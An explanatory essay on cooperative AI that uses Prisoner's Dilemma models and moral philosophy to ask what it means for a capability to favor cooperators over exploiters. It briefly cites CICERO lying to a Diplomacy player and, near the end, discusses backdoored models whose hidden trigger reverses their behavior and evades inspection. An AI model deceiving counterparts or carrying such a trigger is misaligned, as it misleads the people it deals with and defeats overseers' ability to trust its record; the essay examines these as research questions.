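# What it means for a capability to favor cooperators over exploiters

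## What does it mean to promote capabilities that help cooperators more?

Cooperative AI is a field of research on how AI systems can help people, organizations and machines find arrangements that leave all of them better off. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sets out an agenda for the field and sorts the abilities that cooperation needs into four groups: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions such as norms and legal systems. It also includes a chapter on what could go wrong, because most of these abilities are just as useful to an agent that wants to cheat or threaten. A common response is to promote the capabilities that help cooperators more than exploiters. Roughly, a cooperator is an agent disposed to seek outcomes that leave every party to an interaction better off, while an exploiter is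 disposed to gain at the other party's expense, by breach, deceit or threat.

### Mixed motives and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Exploitation requires a conflict of interest, and cooperation requires some shared interest. Game theorists call an interaction mixed-motive when it has both. Two drivers who only want to avoid a collision have no reason to mislead each other about which way they will swerve, but two drivers circling for one parking space might. According to Dafoe and colleagues, the problems of trust, deception and commitment arise in mixed-motive settings.

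In the standard example, the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The numbers here are illustrative, and only their order matters for the basic argument. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

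If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, so two players who reason like this end up with 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated. Going from 1 each to 3 each would be a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off.

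In this game, mutual cooperation yields a total of 6 points for the pair, mutual defection yields 2, and successful exploitation yields 5. An exploiter who meets a trusting partner takes all 5 points, but the pair's total is only one point below the maximum. A capability can therefore change total welfare without changing who comes out ahead, or the reverse.

### Capability and propensity

A capability is something an agent can do, while a propensity is something it tends to do. A language model that can write a convincing lie but almost never does has the capability for deceit without the propensity. In its call for proposals *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in the field, asks applicants to distinguish the two.

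In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players are able to cooperate or defect, and their propensities make one a cooperator and the other an exploiter. So saying that a capability favors cooperators means that the same ability is worth more to a player disposed to cooperate than to one disposed to exploit. This is a stronger claim than "this ability is useful for cooperation", and harder to check. It is also less stable than it looks, because a developer can retrain a system, or a user can give it new instructions, and so change what it does with an ability it already has.

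### Why the same abilities serve both sides

The term "dual-use" comes from Cold War export controls, where it meant goods with both civilian and military uses. It now covers any technology or skill that serves both beneficial and harmful ends. The abilities central to cooperative AI fit this description fairly well.

Understanding others can help an AI system cooperate. A self-driving car, for example, is safer if it can judge whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed the car. That takes some theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. But Dafoe and colleagues observe that knowing a target's weak points is also an advantage in coercion. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) adds that it was never in doubt that advanced AI systems would understand human values. On that view, better understanding does little to settle the worry about what a system will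 do with what it understands.

The same problem is sharper for communication. Where motives are mixed, an agent that wants to cooperate has to send messages that others will believe and tell honest messages from false ones. A liar needs the same two skills. Meta trained its system CICERO to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and then write their moves in secret. CICERO once explained its failure to answer another player by saying "I am on the phone with my gf", an example that *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* takes from earlier work on AI deception. The lie is trivial, but it relies on the same fluency that makes CICERO a good negotiating partner.

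Suppose two players play ten rounds of the game with the payoffs above, and one can commit in advance to a rule that the other can see. A friendly rule would be "I cooperate in all ten rounds if you do, and otherwise I defect in all ten". The other player gets 30 by cooperating throughout and at most 10 otherwise, so both cooperate and both get 30. The first player could instead commit to "I cooperate in four of the ten rounds if you cooperate in all ten, and otherwise I defect in all ten". The other player now gets 12 by complying (four rounds at 3, six at 0) and still at most 10 by refusing. If it cares only about its own payoff, it complies, and the player who made the commitment gets 42. Both rules rely on the same ability to commit, but the second uses it to make an effective threat.

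The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, a unit of its online course, adds a fourth example, punishment. Extortionists rely on it, but so does every social norm, because norms collapse when nobody can sanction a breach. The unit concludes that essentially all capabilities that give an agent influence over others are dual-use. Cooperation can itself depend on coercion. In a legal contract, each party agrees to suffer a penalty if it breaks its word, so both have chosen the coercive element that makes their cooperation work.

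Almost no capability in this area is purely cooperative, so a list of "good" capabilities would be very short. People instead look for capabilities that help cooperation more than exploitation, and hope to advance those first.

### Differential development

The idea that order matters also applies outside cooperation. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) propose that governments and funders reduce risk by changing the relative timing of innovations. They draw on climate policy, where low-emission technologies help curb the harm that other technologies do. More generally, it may help to delay technologies that increase a risk and bring forward those that reduce it, such as defenses, safety measures or safer substitutes. This requires that someone can foresee a technology's effects and that someone can influence when it arrives. They judge that both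 are sometimes possible.

An earlier text of *Differential technology development* (2022) presented the idea as a principle of responsible innovation. The revised text more modestly offers it as a lens that can suggest options for fuller assessment.

A Cooperative AI Foundation course illustrates the idea with fast cars and seat belts. The number of road deaths depends partly on which comes into use first and how long the other takes to follow. The Foundation acknowledges, as a weakness of the example, that it might have been hard to see that seat belts would matter until the first car accidents happened. A second difficulty seems to me more serious for cooperative AI.

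An engineer can work on a seat belt without touching the rest of the car, but the theory of mind that lets a system help someone is the same capability that lets it manipulate them. Differential development can only work here if some capabilities favor cooperation by their nature, or if researchers can build them in a form that does.

### Where the criterion came from

The idea that a tool might favor one side is older than the field. In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, a March 2017 essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander asked whether facts can still persuade anyone in politics. He called logical debate an "asymmetric weapon", meaning one that does more for the good guys than for the bad guys. He classed violence, rhetoric and documentaries as symmetric because they work equally well for either side. Logic, done properly, can only prove true things, so it gives more help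 to whoever is right. In his view, people who use only symmetric weapons may still win, but only by coincidence.

Alexander limited the asymmetry to ideal circumstances, where everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise, and he granted that these may never occur. LessWrong's glossary entry *Asymmetric Weapons* records a 2019 warning from Davis Kingsley that some strategies instead favor the bad guys. The analogy with cooperation is also loose. Alexander's good guys are the people who are right, in a contest that one side wins, but cooperators and exploiters can both gain or both lose from a new ability.

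Dafoe and colleagues brought the idea into AI research in 2020 by asking whether researchers can identify capabilities that are "disproportionately useful" for cooperation that brings Pareto improvements, as opposed to coercion. One candidate they suggested was skill at cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and bind nobody. They reasoned that listeners can ignore a channel that doesn't help them, so a channel that people keep using presumably benefits them. Other candidates were trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that can verify what an agent has observed, all of which help an honest speaker more than a liar. They also asked whether commitments that several parties make together, such as contracts, favor cooperation more than commitments that one party makes alone.

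The case for cheap talk is weaker than the case for verification because it depends on listeners noticing when listening to a channel no longer benefits them, which a good liar tries to prevent. CICERO's excuse about the phone call was cheap talk. Hardware that verifies an observation does not rely on the listener's alertness in the same way, and it gives little help to someone whose claim is false. Dafoe and colleagues hedged all of these suggestions and paired them with a broader hypothesis that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to be good on balance.

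Two years later, on 10 March 2022, Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization, presented an attempt to make the question measurable in a seminar for the Cooperative AI Foundation. The seminar's abstract, in the Foundation's *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI* (2022), starts from the observation that skills which bring success among other agents can reduce social welfare, even when those skills are central to cooperation. Clifton and Martin argued that the Foundation should concentrate on skills that robustly improve social welfare, and called this "differential progress on cooperative intelligence". They added that nobody can know whether such progress is happening without a rigorous definition and a way to measure it, and they presented early-stage work on both. They do not appear to have published that work as a paper. *Towards a Theory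 of AI Personhood*, which adopts their idea, cites a web page for it.

The Cooperative AI Foundation defines cooperative capabilities as "capabilities that lead to increases in social welfare in a wide range of environments". Differential progress is significant progress on these relative to progress on dual-use capabilities, which may not robustly improve welfare. The definition of cooperative capabilities doesn't mention cooperators or exploiters, so a capability can meet it while helping exploiters more. For example, suppose a tool adds 1 to every cooperator's payoff and 3 to every exploiter's, without lowering anyone else's payoff (the numbers are invented). If welfare is the sum of payoffs and the result holds across many environments, the tool counts as a cooperative capability.

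A year after the seminar, *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) combined both ways of thinking in one benchmark, a variant of the board game Diplomacy built to test how well language models cooperate. The benchmark measures cooperative capability by the social welfare the players attain. It also follows a comparative design rule, that skilled play should require capabilities that promote cooperation among all players more than it requires other capabilities. Ordinary Diplomacy fails that rule because a skilled player is likely to put much of their effort into deceiving and undermining the others, and a measure of social welfare is of little or no use there.

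The criterion has since spread more widely than its definition. BlueDot Impact has a course unit called *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* applies the broader idea to proposals for an international AI project, arguing that earlier proposals left out the deliberate acceleration of helpful capabilities. The introductory essay *Cooperative AI*, by a member of the Cooperative AI Foundation's staff, gives a reason for the field to care whether a capability helps cooperators more. It argues that dangerous capabilities are being developed elsewhere anyway, so the useful work is to study them as they emerge and encourage the beneficial side. The Foundation still invites research on how far differential development of cooperative capabilities is possible, and its course tells students that there is no clear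 answer yet about what it would look like in practice.

### What the phrase leaves open

That difficulty is partly empirical, but it also comes partly from the wording. Consider an ability to tell, before a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, whether the other player intends to cooperate. Someone who wants to know whether this ability favors cooperators must make three choices.

One choice is whether to compare people or uses. Alexander compared the people who hold a weapon, which corresponds to asking what the ability does for cooperators and what it does for exploiters. Dafoe and colleagues compared uses, which corresponds to asking how much the ability adds to cooperative acts and how much it adds to coercive ones, whoever performs them. Honest traders could use it to pick reliable partners, and swindlers could use it to pick trusting victims.

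How much an ability helps cooperators also depends on the situation before they gained it. Suppose cooperators become able to read intentions. If nobody could do so before, cooperators were meeting exploiters by chance. If exploiters already could, they were seeking out trusting partners and avoiding one another, and cooperators were doing worse. Cooperators gain more from the ability in the second case.

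The last choice is how to measure benefit. Suppose a cooperator with the ability meets an exploiter who would otherwise have taken 5 and left it with 0. Because the cooperator is forewarned, it defects, and both get 1. The cooperator has gained 1 in absolute terms and 5 relative to the exploiter, because a gap of 5 has closed. But the pair's total has fallen from 5 to 2, so social welfare in this encounter is down by 3. It recovers only if exploiters who can no longer find a victim start to cooperate.

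## Are cooperators and exploiters kinds of agent or kinds of action?

The question of whether a capability favors cooperators can be about the agents who have it or about what they do with it. If cooperators and exploiters both acquire the capability, we can compare how each did before and after.

On the agent reading, G(cooperators) is the average change in a cooperator's payoff per encounter, and G(exploiters) is the same figure for an exploiter. The capability favors cooperators if

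G(cooperators) > G(exploiters).

On the action reading, g(cooperate) is the average change in what an agent gets from a cooperative act, such as keeping a bargain. The change in what it gets from an exploitative act, such as breaking a bargain, is g(exploit). It makes no difference who performs the act. The capability favors cooperation if

g(cooperate) > g(exploit).

The two inequalities look alike but need different evidence. To apply the agent test, a researcher must decide which agents are cooperators and track everything they do, including when they behave badly. To apply the action test, the researcher only has to classify the acts as cooperative or exploitative, regardless of who performed them.

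### Dafoe's two comparisons

Allan Dafoe has used both readings. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, on which he is lead author, mostly compares uses of a capability rather than kinds of agent in its chapter on downsides. It contrasts cooperation with coercion, which it defines as an attempt to get something from another party through threats or force, and any agent might do either.

Some cases in the same chapter don't fit this comparison. Many people think it is good that a parent can physically stop a child from running into the road, or that a state has a monopoly on violence, though both are coercion by the paper's definition. Dafoe and colleagues conclude that whether greater cooperative or coercive competence is good for society depends on who gains it, which is a point about agents.

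Dafoe, by then director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, spoke almost entirely about agents in an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. He described cooperative skill as beneficial "in the hands of the good guys" and potentially harmful in the hands of antisocial actors. He expects a broad rise in cooperative skill to help both groups, and he bets that the total effect is good. He could be right even if antisocial actors gained more on average than cooperators, so his bet doesn't depend on cooperative skill passing the agent test.

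The change of wording matters because the two classifications only partly overlap. Gang members who are loyal to one another, for example, are antisocial actors who regularly perform cooperative acts.

### Gauthier's two types

If cooperators are a kind of agent, we need to define which agents count. "Agents that always cooperate" is a poor definition, because such an agent gets 0 from every exploiter it meets in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for research proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, separates cooperativeness from pure altruism for this reason. The Foundation thinks people would rarely deploy an agent that anyone can exploit, and it wants propensities that lead to mutual benefit even when "exploiter agents" are around.

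In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which tries to derive moral constraints from rational self-interest, the philosopher David Gauthier draws a sturdier distinction between types of agent. His straightforward maximizer always picks the act that gives it the higher payoff. His constrained maximizer cooperates with those it expects to cooperate in return and defects against everyone else. Both are self-interested, but they differ in whether they keep a bargain when breaking it would give them a higher payoff.

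Gauthier argued that the constrained type does better, provided there are enough such agents and they can usually recognize one another. His argument doesn't require what he called "transparency", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains as having intentions completely visible to others. Humans fall short of that, but we predict one another well enough to count as "translucent". According to Koons (1994), Gauthier's central argument is that among translucent people, someone who really is a constrained maximizer is more likely to be taken for one.

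A small model with the payoffs from the earlier example shows how much recognition this takes. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognize each other with probability p and both cooperate. When one meets a straightforward maximizer, it wrongly trusts the stranger with probability q. In all other cases both players defect and get 1. The average payoffs are then:

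- constrained maximizer: 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q
- straightforward maximizer: 1 + 4rq

Suppose a constrained agent gains 2 when it and another constrained agent recognize each other and cooperate, and loses 1 when an exploiter fools it, while the exploiter gains 4. Let p be the chance that two constrained agents recognize each other when they meet, and q the chance that an exploiter fools a constrained agent. If half the population is constrained, constrained agents do better than exploiters only when p is more than 2.5 times q. If one agent in ten is constrained, p has to be more than 6.5 times q.

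Now suppose everyone becomes more persuasive, so that honest and dishonest people are both easier to believe. As an illustration, let p rise from 0.6 to 0.9 and q from 0.1 to 0.2. If half the population is constrained, constrained maximizers gain 0.25 per encounter and straightforward maximizers gain 0.20, so the change favors cooperators. If only one agent in five is constrained, the gains are 0.04 and 0.08, so it favors exploiters. With these figures, persuasiveness favors cooperators only when more than a third of the population is constrained. On the agent reading, then, a capability favors cooperators or exploiters only relative to a particular population.

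*Cooperative Agents*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course, makes a similar point with an interactive repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an agent design's success depends heavily on its surroundings. The unit describes formally defining a cooperative agent as "tricky" and a matter of ongoing research.

The philosopher Peter Danielson treated agents as computer programs that can read one another before they move. His "reciprocal cooperator" cooperates only with programs that would cooperate if it did and defect if it didn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it does as well as a constrained maximizer against copies of itself, constrained maximizers and unconditional defectors. But when it meets a program that cooperates unconditionally, it defects and gets a payoff of 5, where a constrained maximizer would cooperate and get 3. The same program is therefore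 a cooperator among wary partners and an exploiter among trusting ones. It hasn't lied or broken a promise, so these usual signs of exploitation don't settle how to classify it. A test that classifies agents has to put this one in one group or the other, and if there are many such programs, that choice could determine the result.

### How much patience cooperation needs

The action reading compares the payoffs of individual acts, so it doesn't require classifying Danielson's program. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting always has a higher payoff than cooperating, and no capability can change that without changing the game. The comparison becomes more informative when the same players meet again.

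The payoffs are usually labeled T for the temptation to defect against a cooperator, R for the reward of mutual cooperation, P for the punishment of mutual defection, and S for the sucker's payoff. In the earlier example they are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose that after each round the players meet again with probability δ, which is called the "shadow of the future". On one account, it explains why people tip better in local restaurants than in distant ones. Mathematically, it makes little difference whether δ is the chance of another round or how much a player values the next round compared with this one, so δ can also measure patience.

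Suppose also that each player responds to any defection by defecting forever after. A player who keeps cooperating can expect

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A player who defects now gets T once and P in every later round, which comes to

T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperating pays at least as well when R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging that gives

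δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, cooperation can last if the chance of meeting again is at least 2/4, or 0.5. The table shows how some hypothetical capabilities would affect that threshold.

| What the capability changes | T | R | P | Patience needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Kept bargains are worth 1 more | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Kept bargains are worth 1 more, betrayal 2 more | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
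| Kept bargains are worth 1 more, betrayal 1.5 more | 6.5 | 4 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Mutual defection hurts less | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |

The fourth capability favors exploitation by the simple inequality, because it adds more to the payoff of an exploitative act than to that of a cooperative one. But it also makes cooperation slightly easier to sustain. If retaliation is permanent, a player can betray a partner only once but can collect the reward of cooperation in every round, so at these payoffs one extra point of reward offsets two extra points of temptation. The simple inequality therefore seems to be the right test for strangers who will never meet again, while the threshold seems right for partners who expect to keep meeting.

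Anyone who looked only at the two acts would miss the effect in the last row. Nothing about keeping or breaking a bargain has changed, but the breakdown that follows a betrayal is now more comfortable, so the threat of it deters less. The formula also leaves out S, so a tool that let swindlers do twice the damage for the same gain would not change the threshold.

A low threshold means that cooperation can last once it has started, but not that it will start, since two players who expect each other to defect forever have no reason to do anything else. The players must also be uncertain when the relationship will end. If both know which round is the last, then however patient they are, they have no reason to cooperate in it, and so no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the beginning.

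### Cheap talk and the listener's mistakes

Dafoe and colleagues' suggestion about cheap talk is a claim about actions. It relies on listeners to ignore a channel that doesn't benefit them, and numbers show how much effort that takes.

Suppose a speaker announces "I will cooperate". A listener who believes the message cooperates, and one who doesn't believe it defects, leaving both players with 1. If the listener believes the message, an honest speaker gets 3, a gain of 2, while a liar gets 5, a gain of 4. Lying therefore gains twice as much per believed message, so honesty does better overall only if the listener's freedom to stop listening offsets that advantage.

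If the listener can't tell speakers apart, that freedom does surprisingly little. The listener gains 2 by believing an honest speaker and loses 1 by believing a liar, so they do better to keep believing as long as more than a third of speakers are honest. A sensible listener will therefore keep using a channel on which 60% of speakers lie. The channel is rewarding on balance, as Dafoe and colleagues require, but most of the benefit to speakers goes to liars. A listener who thinks half the speakers are honest when only a fifth are will also keep believing, and will average 0.6, although they could have had 1 by ignoring everyone.

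The argument works better when the same two parties meet repeatedly. Over ten encounters, an honest speaker whom the listener always believes gains 20. A liar gains 4 if the listener stops believing after one lie, 20 if it takes five lies and 24 if it takes six. So the suggestion holds, in this example, if the listener stops believing the liar before the fifth lie. Suspicion alone isn't enough, because a listener who stops believing an honest speaker after four messages and a liar after two lets each of them gain 8.

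A liar can also change listeners. Someone who lies once to each of ten people gains 40, even if none of them ever listens again. A rating system that passed the first victim's warning to the other nine would prevent this, limiting the liar's gain to 4. Dafoe and colleagues describe a reputation as an asset that its owner can put up as collateral. Cheap talk probably does favor cooperative acts when a reputation system backs it, but Dafoe and colleagues' case for this looks weak to nonexistent among strangers.

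The paper also notes that cheap talk generally works better the more the parties' interests agree, and that when their interests are completely opposed, no message is worth listening to. Cheap talk is therefore most useful for cooperation when the parties have the least reason to cheat.

### Where the two readings separate

A formula connects the readings. Suppose an agent performs cooperative acts in a share a of its encounters and exploitative acts in the rest, and the capability doesn't change that share. Then its gain is

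G = a × g(cooperate) + (1 − a) × g(exploit).

If cooperators always cooperate (a = 1) and exploiters always exploit (a = 0), then G(cooperators) equals g(cooperate) and G(exploiters) equals g(exploit), so the two tests are the same. This may be why people switch between them without noticing.

Real agents mix honest deals with cheating. Suppose cooperators deal honestly in 90% of their encounters and exploiters in 50%, and both cheat in the rest. If a given act brings the same extra payoff to whoever performs it, the difference between the two types' gains is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 times the difference between the two acts' gains, so it has the same sign but is smaller. The agent and action readings can lead to opposite conclusions when agents mix acts and the same act brings a larger extra payoff to one type than to the other.

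Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new contract tool makes honest deals easier to enforce. Partners already trusted cooperators, so the tool adds only 1 to each honest deal a cooperator makes. Partners distrusted exploiters and offered them poor terms, so it adds 3 to each honest deal an exploiter makes. It adds nothing to exploitation.

| | Share of honest deals | Gain per honest deal | Average gain |
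|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Exploiters | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

On the action reading, the tool plainly favors cooperation. On the agent reading, it favors exploiters. (Whether real binding commitments distribute their benefits this way is a separate matter.)

The reverse can happen too. Imagine a tool that makes threats more believable and does nothing for honest deals. Exploiters make threats in half their encounters, but they already have a fearsome reputation, so the tool adds only 1 to their payoff from each threat. Cooperators make threats in 10% of their encounters, mostly to collect unpaid debts. Nobody took those threats seriously before, so the tool adds 6 to their payoff from each one. Averaged over all encounters, exploiters gain 0.5 and cooperators gain 0.6. The tool would fail an action test that counts every threat as exploitative, but it would pass an agent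 test.

The contract tool fails on the agent reading, but that may not be a fault. The tool gives exploiters a reason to deal honestly, which the calculation above ignores because it holds their behavior fixed. Suppose that before the tool existed, an exploiter made 1 from an honest deal and 3 from a swindle, for an average of 2. With the tool, an honest deal makes 4. An exploiter that cares only about payoffs now deals honestly every time and averages 4, so its gain is 2 instead of 1.5. The tool therefore does worse on the agent test than it did in the earlier calculation, even though exploiters have stopped swindling people. Cooperators also benefit because fewer people cheat them, but they gain more than exploiters only if that benefit is worth more than 1.1 per encounter.

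The agent reading still has some merit here. The exploiters' disposition hasn't changed, and they now have more money and a record of honest dealing to use wherever the contract doesn't reach. Game theorists have studied a version of this in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round, where two selfish players ought to defect throughout. Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that if one player thinks the other might be a natural reciprocator, both can cooperate in equilibrium until shortly before the end. For most of that game, someone who recorded only acts would see two cooperators. The exploiters' disposition matters a good deal if the largest opportunities for theft lie outside the contracts, but hardly at all if contracts cover nearly everything they could do.

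### Are types stable enough to test?

The agent reading assumes that an agent's type stays fixed while someone measures its gains. Gauthier's critics doubted this before anyone applied the idea to AI. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improved the model by allowing for accidental exploitation, but argued that the case for choosing to be a constrained maximizer still fails, and can be said to work only for a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. In the model above, a newcomer compares the two types while r, p and q stay fixed. If everyone else is choosing too, r changes with their choices, and a result about two fixed groups may no longer hold.

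An agent can also imitate a type. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, observed that it would be best to appear trustworthy while really remaining prudent. He granted, for the sake of testing Gauthier's view, that people are too translucent to manage this. In the population that is half constrained, with p at 0.9 and q at 0.2, constrained maximizers average 1.8 and straightforward maximizers average 1.4. If we drop Parfit's concession and suppose that straightforward maximizers learn to imitate constrained ones perfectly, q also rises to 0.9. Constrained maximizers then average 1.45 and straightforward maximizers 2.8.

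In some ways, AI systems fit the idea of a fixed type better than people do. Danielson regarded a conditional strategy as an algorithm that defines a kind of player, and a program is almost literally that. In the 80,000 Hours interview, host Rob Wiblin pointed out that a developer can copy a model and show that it consistently accepts a certain kind of bargain, which nobody can do with a person.

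Wiblin also raised the main difficulty with this, which is that someone can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model behave completely differently. Dafoe agreed, saying that humans find it hard to reverse their goals and persona entirely, but in principle a single neuron could do it for an AI system, so the system's history might be a poor guide to its goals. He doubted that letting other parties inspect the network would solve the problem, because its owner could hide the backdoor too well for them to find.

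I think these objections limit the agent reading but don't defeat it. An agent's type only has to last as long as the gains are being measured. Researchers can study how long it lasts, and the Cooperative AI Foundation asks for work on how well cooperation-relevant propensities survive further optimization pressure. Researchers could also replace the two labels with the measured share of cooperative acts, the a in the formula, which makes being a cooperator a matter of degree. Neither reply helps much against a deliberate backdoor, because a backdoored model will have an excellent record until its trigger appears.

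Measuring acts raises some of the same difficulties. The Foundation notes that some propensities, such as punitiveness, can support cooperation in one context and lead to conflict in another. The same is true of the acts they produce. Permanent defection after a betrayal looks like hostility in any single round, but the patience threshold for cooperation depends on that punishment.

### AI delegates and the difference between skill and niceness

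A further objection is that many AI agents will have no type of their own, because they will act for someone else. Dafoe made this point to 80,000 Hours by separating cooperative skill from niceness. He said people often use "cooperative" to mean generous or altruistic, but his research program is about the ability to solve cooperation problems. In a deal, he would want his AI system to be "a faithful delegate" to his interests. Since other people want the same, he expects that systems in bargaining settings won't necessarily stay as nice as today's assistants, which he said deal mainly with individual users.

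The Cooperative AI Foundation similarly thinks most people and companies would choose an assistant that negotiates well for its owner over one that always puts the common good first.

An agent can be kind without being good at cooperating, or the reverse. Suppose a seller would accept 60 for a machine and a buyer would pay up to 100. Two kind delegates who can't work out what the other side needs might fail to reach a deal. Two selfish but skillful delegates might settle on 85, which leaves the seller 25 better off and the buyer 15. The selfish pair has performed the cooperative act, although neither delegate cared about the other side. It's hard to say whether they are cooperators, because each would presumably have cheated if its owner had wanted that and it had expected to get away with it.

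One answer is to assign the type to the principal, the person or company that the delegate serves. G(cooperators) is then the average gain of principals who want fair deals, and G(exploiters) is the average gain of those who don't. This keeps the agent reading but changes how a developer can use the result. A developer who sells the same faithful delegate to everyone gives any new capability to both groups, so the test also depends on each group's share of the customers.

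Another answer is that a delegate can be faithful within limits. The Foundation's course mentions Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022 that uses written principles to guide a model's fine-tuning. The principles the course quotes tell the model to avoid responses that encourage illegal or unethical behavior. A delegate that won't lie for any principal partly has a type of its own. Suppose a new capability adds 2 to the payoff of every exploitative act and nothing to cooperative ones. Exploiters who cheat in half their encounters gain an average of 1 per encounter. If their delegates refuse half of the instructions to cheat and deal honestly instead, the share of encounters with cheating falls to a quarter and the average gain falls to 0.5.

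Limits like these have a drawback, because a principal who wants to cheat can look for a less scrupulous delegate. Honest principals may also worry that a delegate with these limits will bargain less hard for them. The course asks students why AI companies would avoid training their agents to dislike unequal outcomes unless outside pressure or an agreement between companies required it. The likely reason is competition for customers.

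Dafoe has also suggested having two delegates bargain inside a sealed environment that releases only a proposed agreement or a report that there is no deal. Negotiators often conceal what they know because the other side could use it against them, and they would have less reason to do so if nothing else could leave the environment. Being frank would become more useful and fishing for secrets less useful, whoever the principals are. The proposal therefore does well if cooperators and exploiters are kinds of action, and it requires no claim about kinds of agent. But the seller's delegate could still insist that its principal won't take less than 80.

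## What should the gain be compared with?

The formulas for the agent and action readings measure a change in payoff, but they don't specify the baseline, the situation to compare against. People who use different baselines can disagree about whom a capability favors even if they agree about every payoff.

Suppose the capability is skill at predicting what the other party to a deal will do. The table gives invented average payoffs per period.

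| Who has the capability | Cooperator | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 4 |
| Only cooperators | 5 | 3 |
| Only exploiters | 1 | 7 |
| Both | 4 | 4.5 |

As in the earlier example of reading intentions, exploiters use the skill to find trusting partners, and cooperators use it to avoid swindlers. When both have it, cooperators spot most swindles in advance and find good deals with one another faster.

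Three comparisons come directly from these figures. Adoption is one-sided when only one kind of agent has the capability, and general when both do.

| Comparison | Cooperators' gain | Exploiters' gain |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided adoption against no adoption | 5 − 3 = 2 | 7 − 4 = 3 |
| General adoption against no adoption | 4 − 3 = 1 | 4.5 − 4 = 0.5 |
| Catching up with rivals that already have it | 4 − 1 = 3 | 4.5 − 3 = 1.5 |

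Exploiters gain more as sole possessors of a capability, but cooperators gain more if everyone gets it or if each side is catching up with the other. We can also compare the capability arriving now with it arriving when it would have come anyway, which requires dates as well as payoffs.

The verdict reverses because the two sides' skills interact. If their effects simply added up, general adoption would leave cooperators where they began, because they would gain 2 from their own skill and lose 2 from the exploiters' skill. Exploiters would gain 3 and lose 1, ending up 2 ahead. In the table, cooperators instead end up 1 ahead and exploiters only 0.5 ahead, because prediction helps a swindler less when the victims can predict too. An experimenter who gave the skill to only one side at a time would not detect this interaction.

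Catching up can look valuable only because falling behind is bad. If the last row of the payoff table were 2.5 for cooperators and 3.5 for exploiters, cooperators would still gain more than exploiters by catching up (1.5 against 0.5), but general adoption would leave both sides 0.5 worse off than if nobody had invented the capability.

### Who adopts, and what a delay costs

With the original payoffs, each side does better by adopting the capability, whatever the other side does. Cooperators get 5 instead of 3 if exploiters lack it, and 4 instead of 1 if exploiters have it. Exploiters get 7 instead of 4 if cooperators lack it, and 4.5 instead of 3 if cooperators have it. If both are free to adopt it, one-sided adoption leads to adoption by both, which leaves both better off than if neither had adopted it.

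The same reasoning holds with the altered last row, where both sides adopt the capability and end up worse off, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. So everyone wanting a capability is no evidence that its spread is good.

General adoption also takes time. Suppose exploiters get the capability L periods before cooperators do. In each of those periods cooperators get 1 instead of 3, so they lose 2L. Once cooperators have the capability too, they get 1 more per period than they did originally, so recovering the loss takes another 2L periods. If L is 5, cooperators lose 10 and break even 15 periods after exploiters first adopted.

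Cooperators take much longer to come out ahead of exploiters in total gains since the capability first appeared. By the end of a five-period lead, exploiters have gained 15 and cooperators have lost 10. The difference of 25 then shrinks by 0.5 per period, so it takes another 50 periods to disappear. General adoption favors cooperators throughout those 50 periods, even though exploiters are still ahead in total gains.

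Cooperators may never recover at all. A newer capability could replace this one within 3L periods of its first appearance, or exploiters could use their lead to stop others from catching up. Impatience has a similar effect. If δ again measures patience, cooperators come out ahead overall only when

δ^L > 2/3.

If each period counts 10% less than the one before (δ = 0.9), cooperators can recover from a lead of three periods but not four.

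### When the capability would have come anyway

Comparing with no adoption gives a developer credit for every period in which people have the capability. If someone else would have developed it soon afterwards, most of that credit is undeserved, because the developer only made it available sooner.

Suppose that without a certain research project exploiters would get the capability in period 10 and cooperators in period 14. The project can bring forward one date or both. These are the total effects over time, using the original payoffs:

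| What the project changes | Exploiters get it | Cooperators get it | Cooperators' total gain | Exploiters' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Both dates, by two periods | 8 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the exploiters' date | 8 | 14 | −4 | 6 |
| Only the cooperators' date | 10 | 12 | 6 | −5 |

When both dates move two periods earlier, cooperators are exploited for two more periods early on and two fewer later. These cancel, leaving two extra periods of general adoption, worth 2 to cooperators and 1 to exploiters. This is true for any length of the exploiters' lead, provided the project doesn't change that length and later payoffs count as much as earlier ones.

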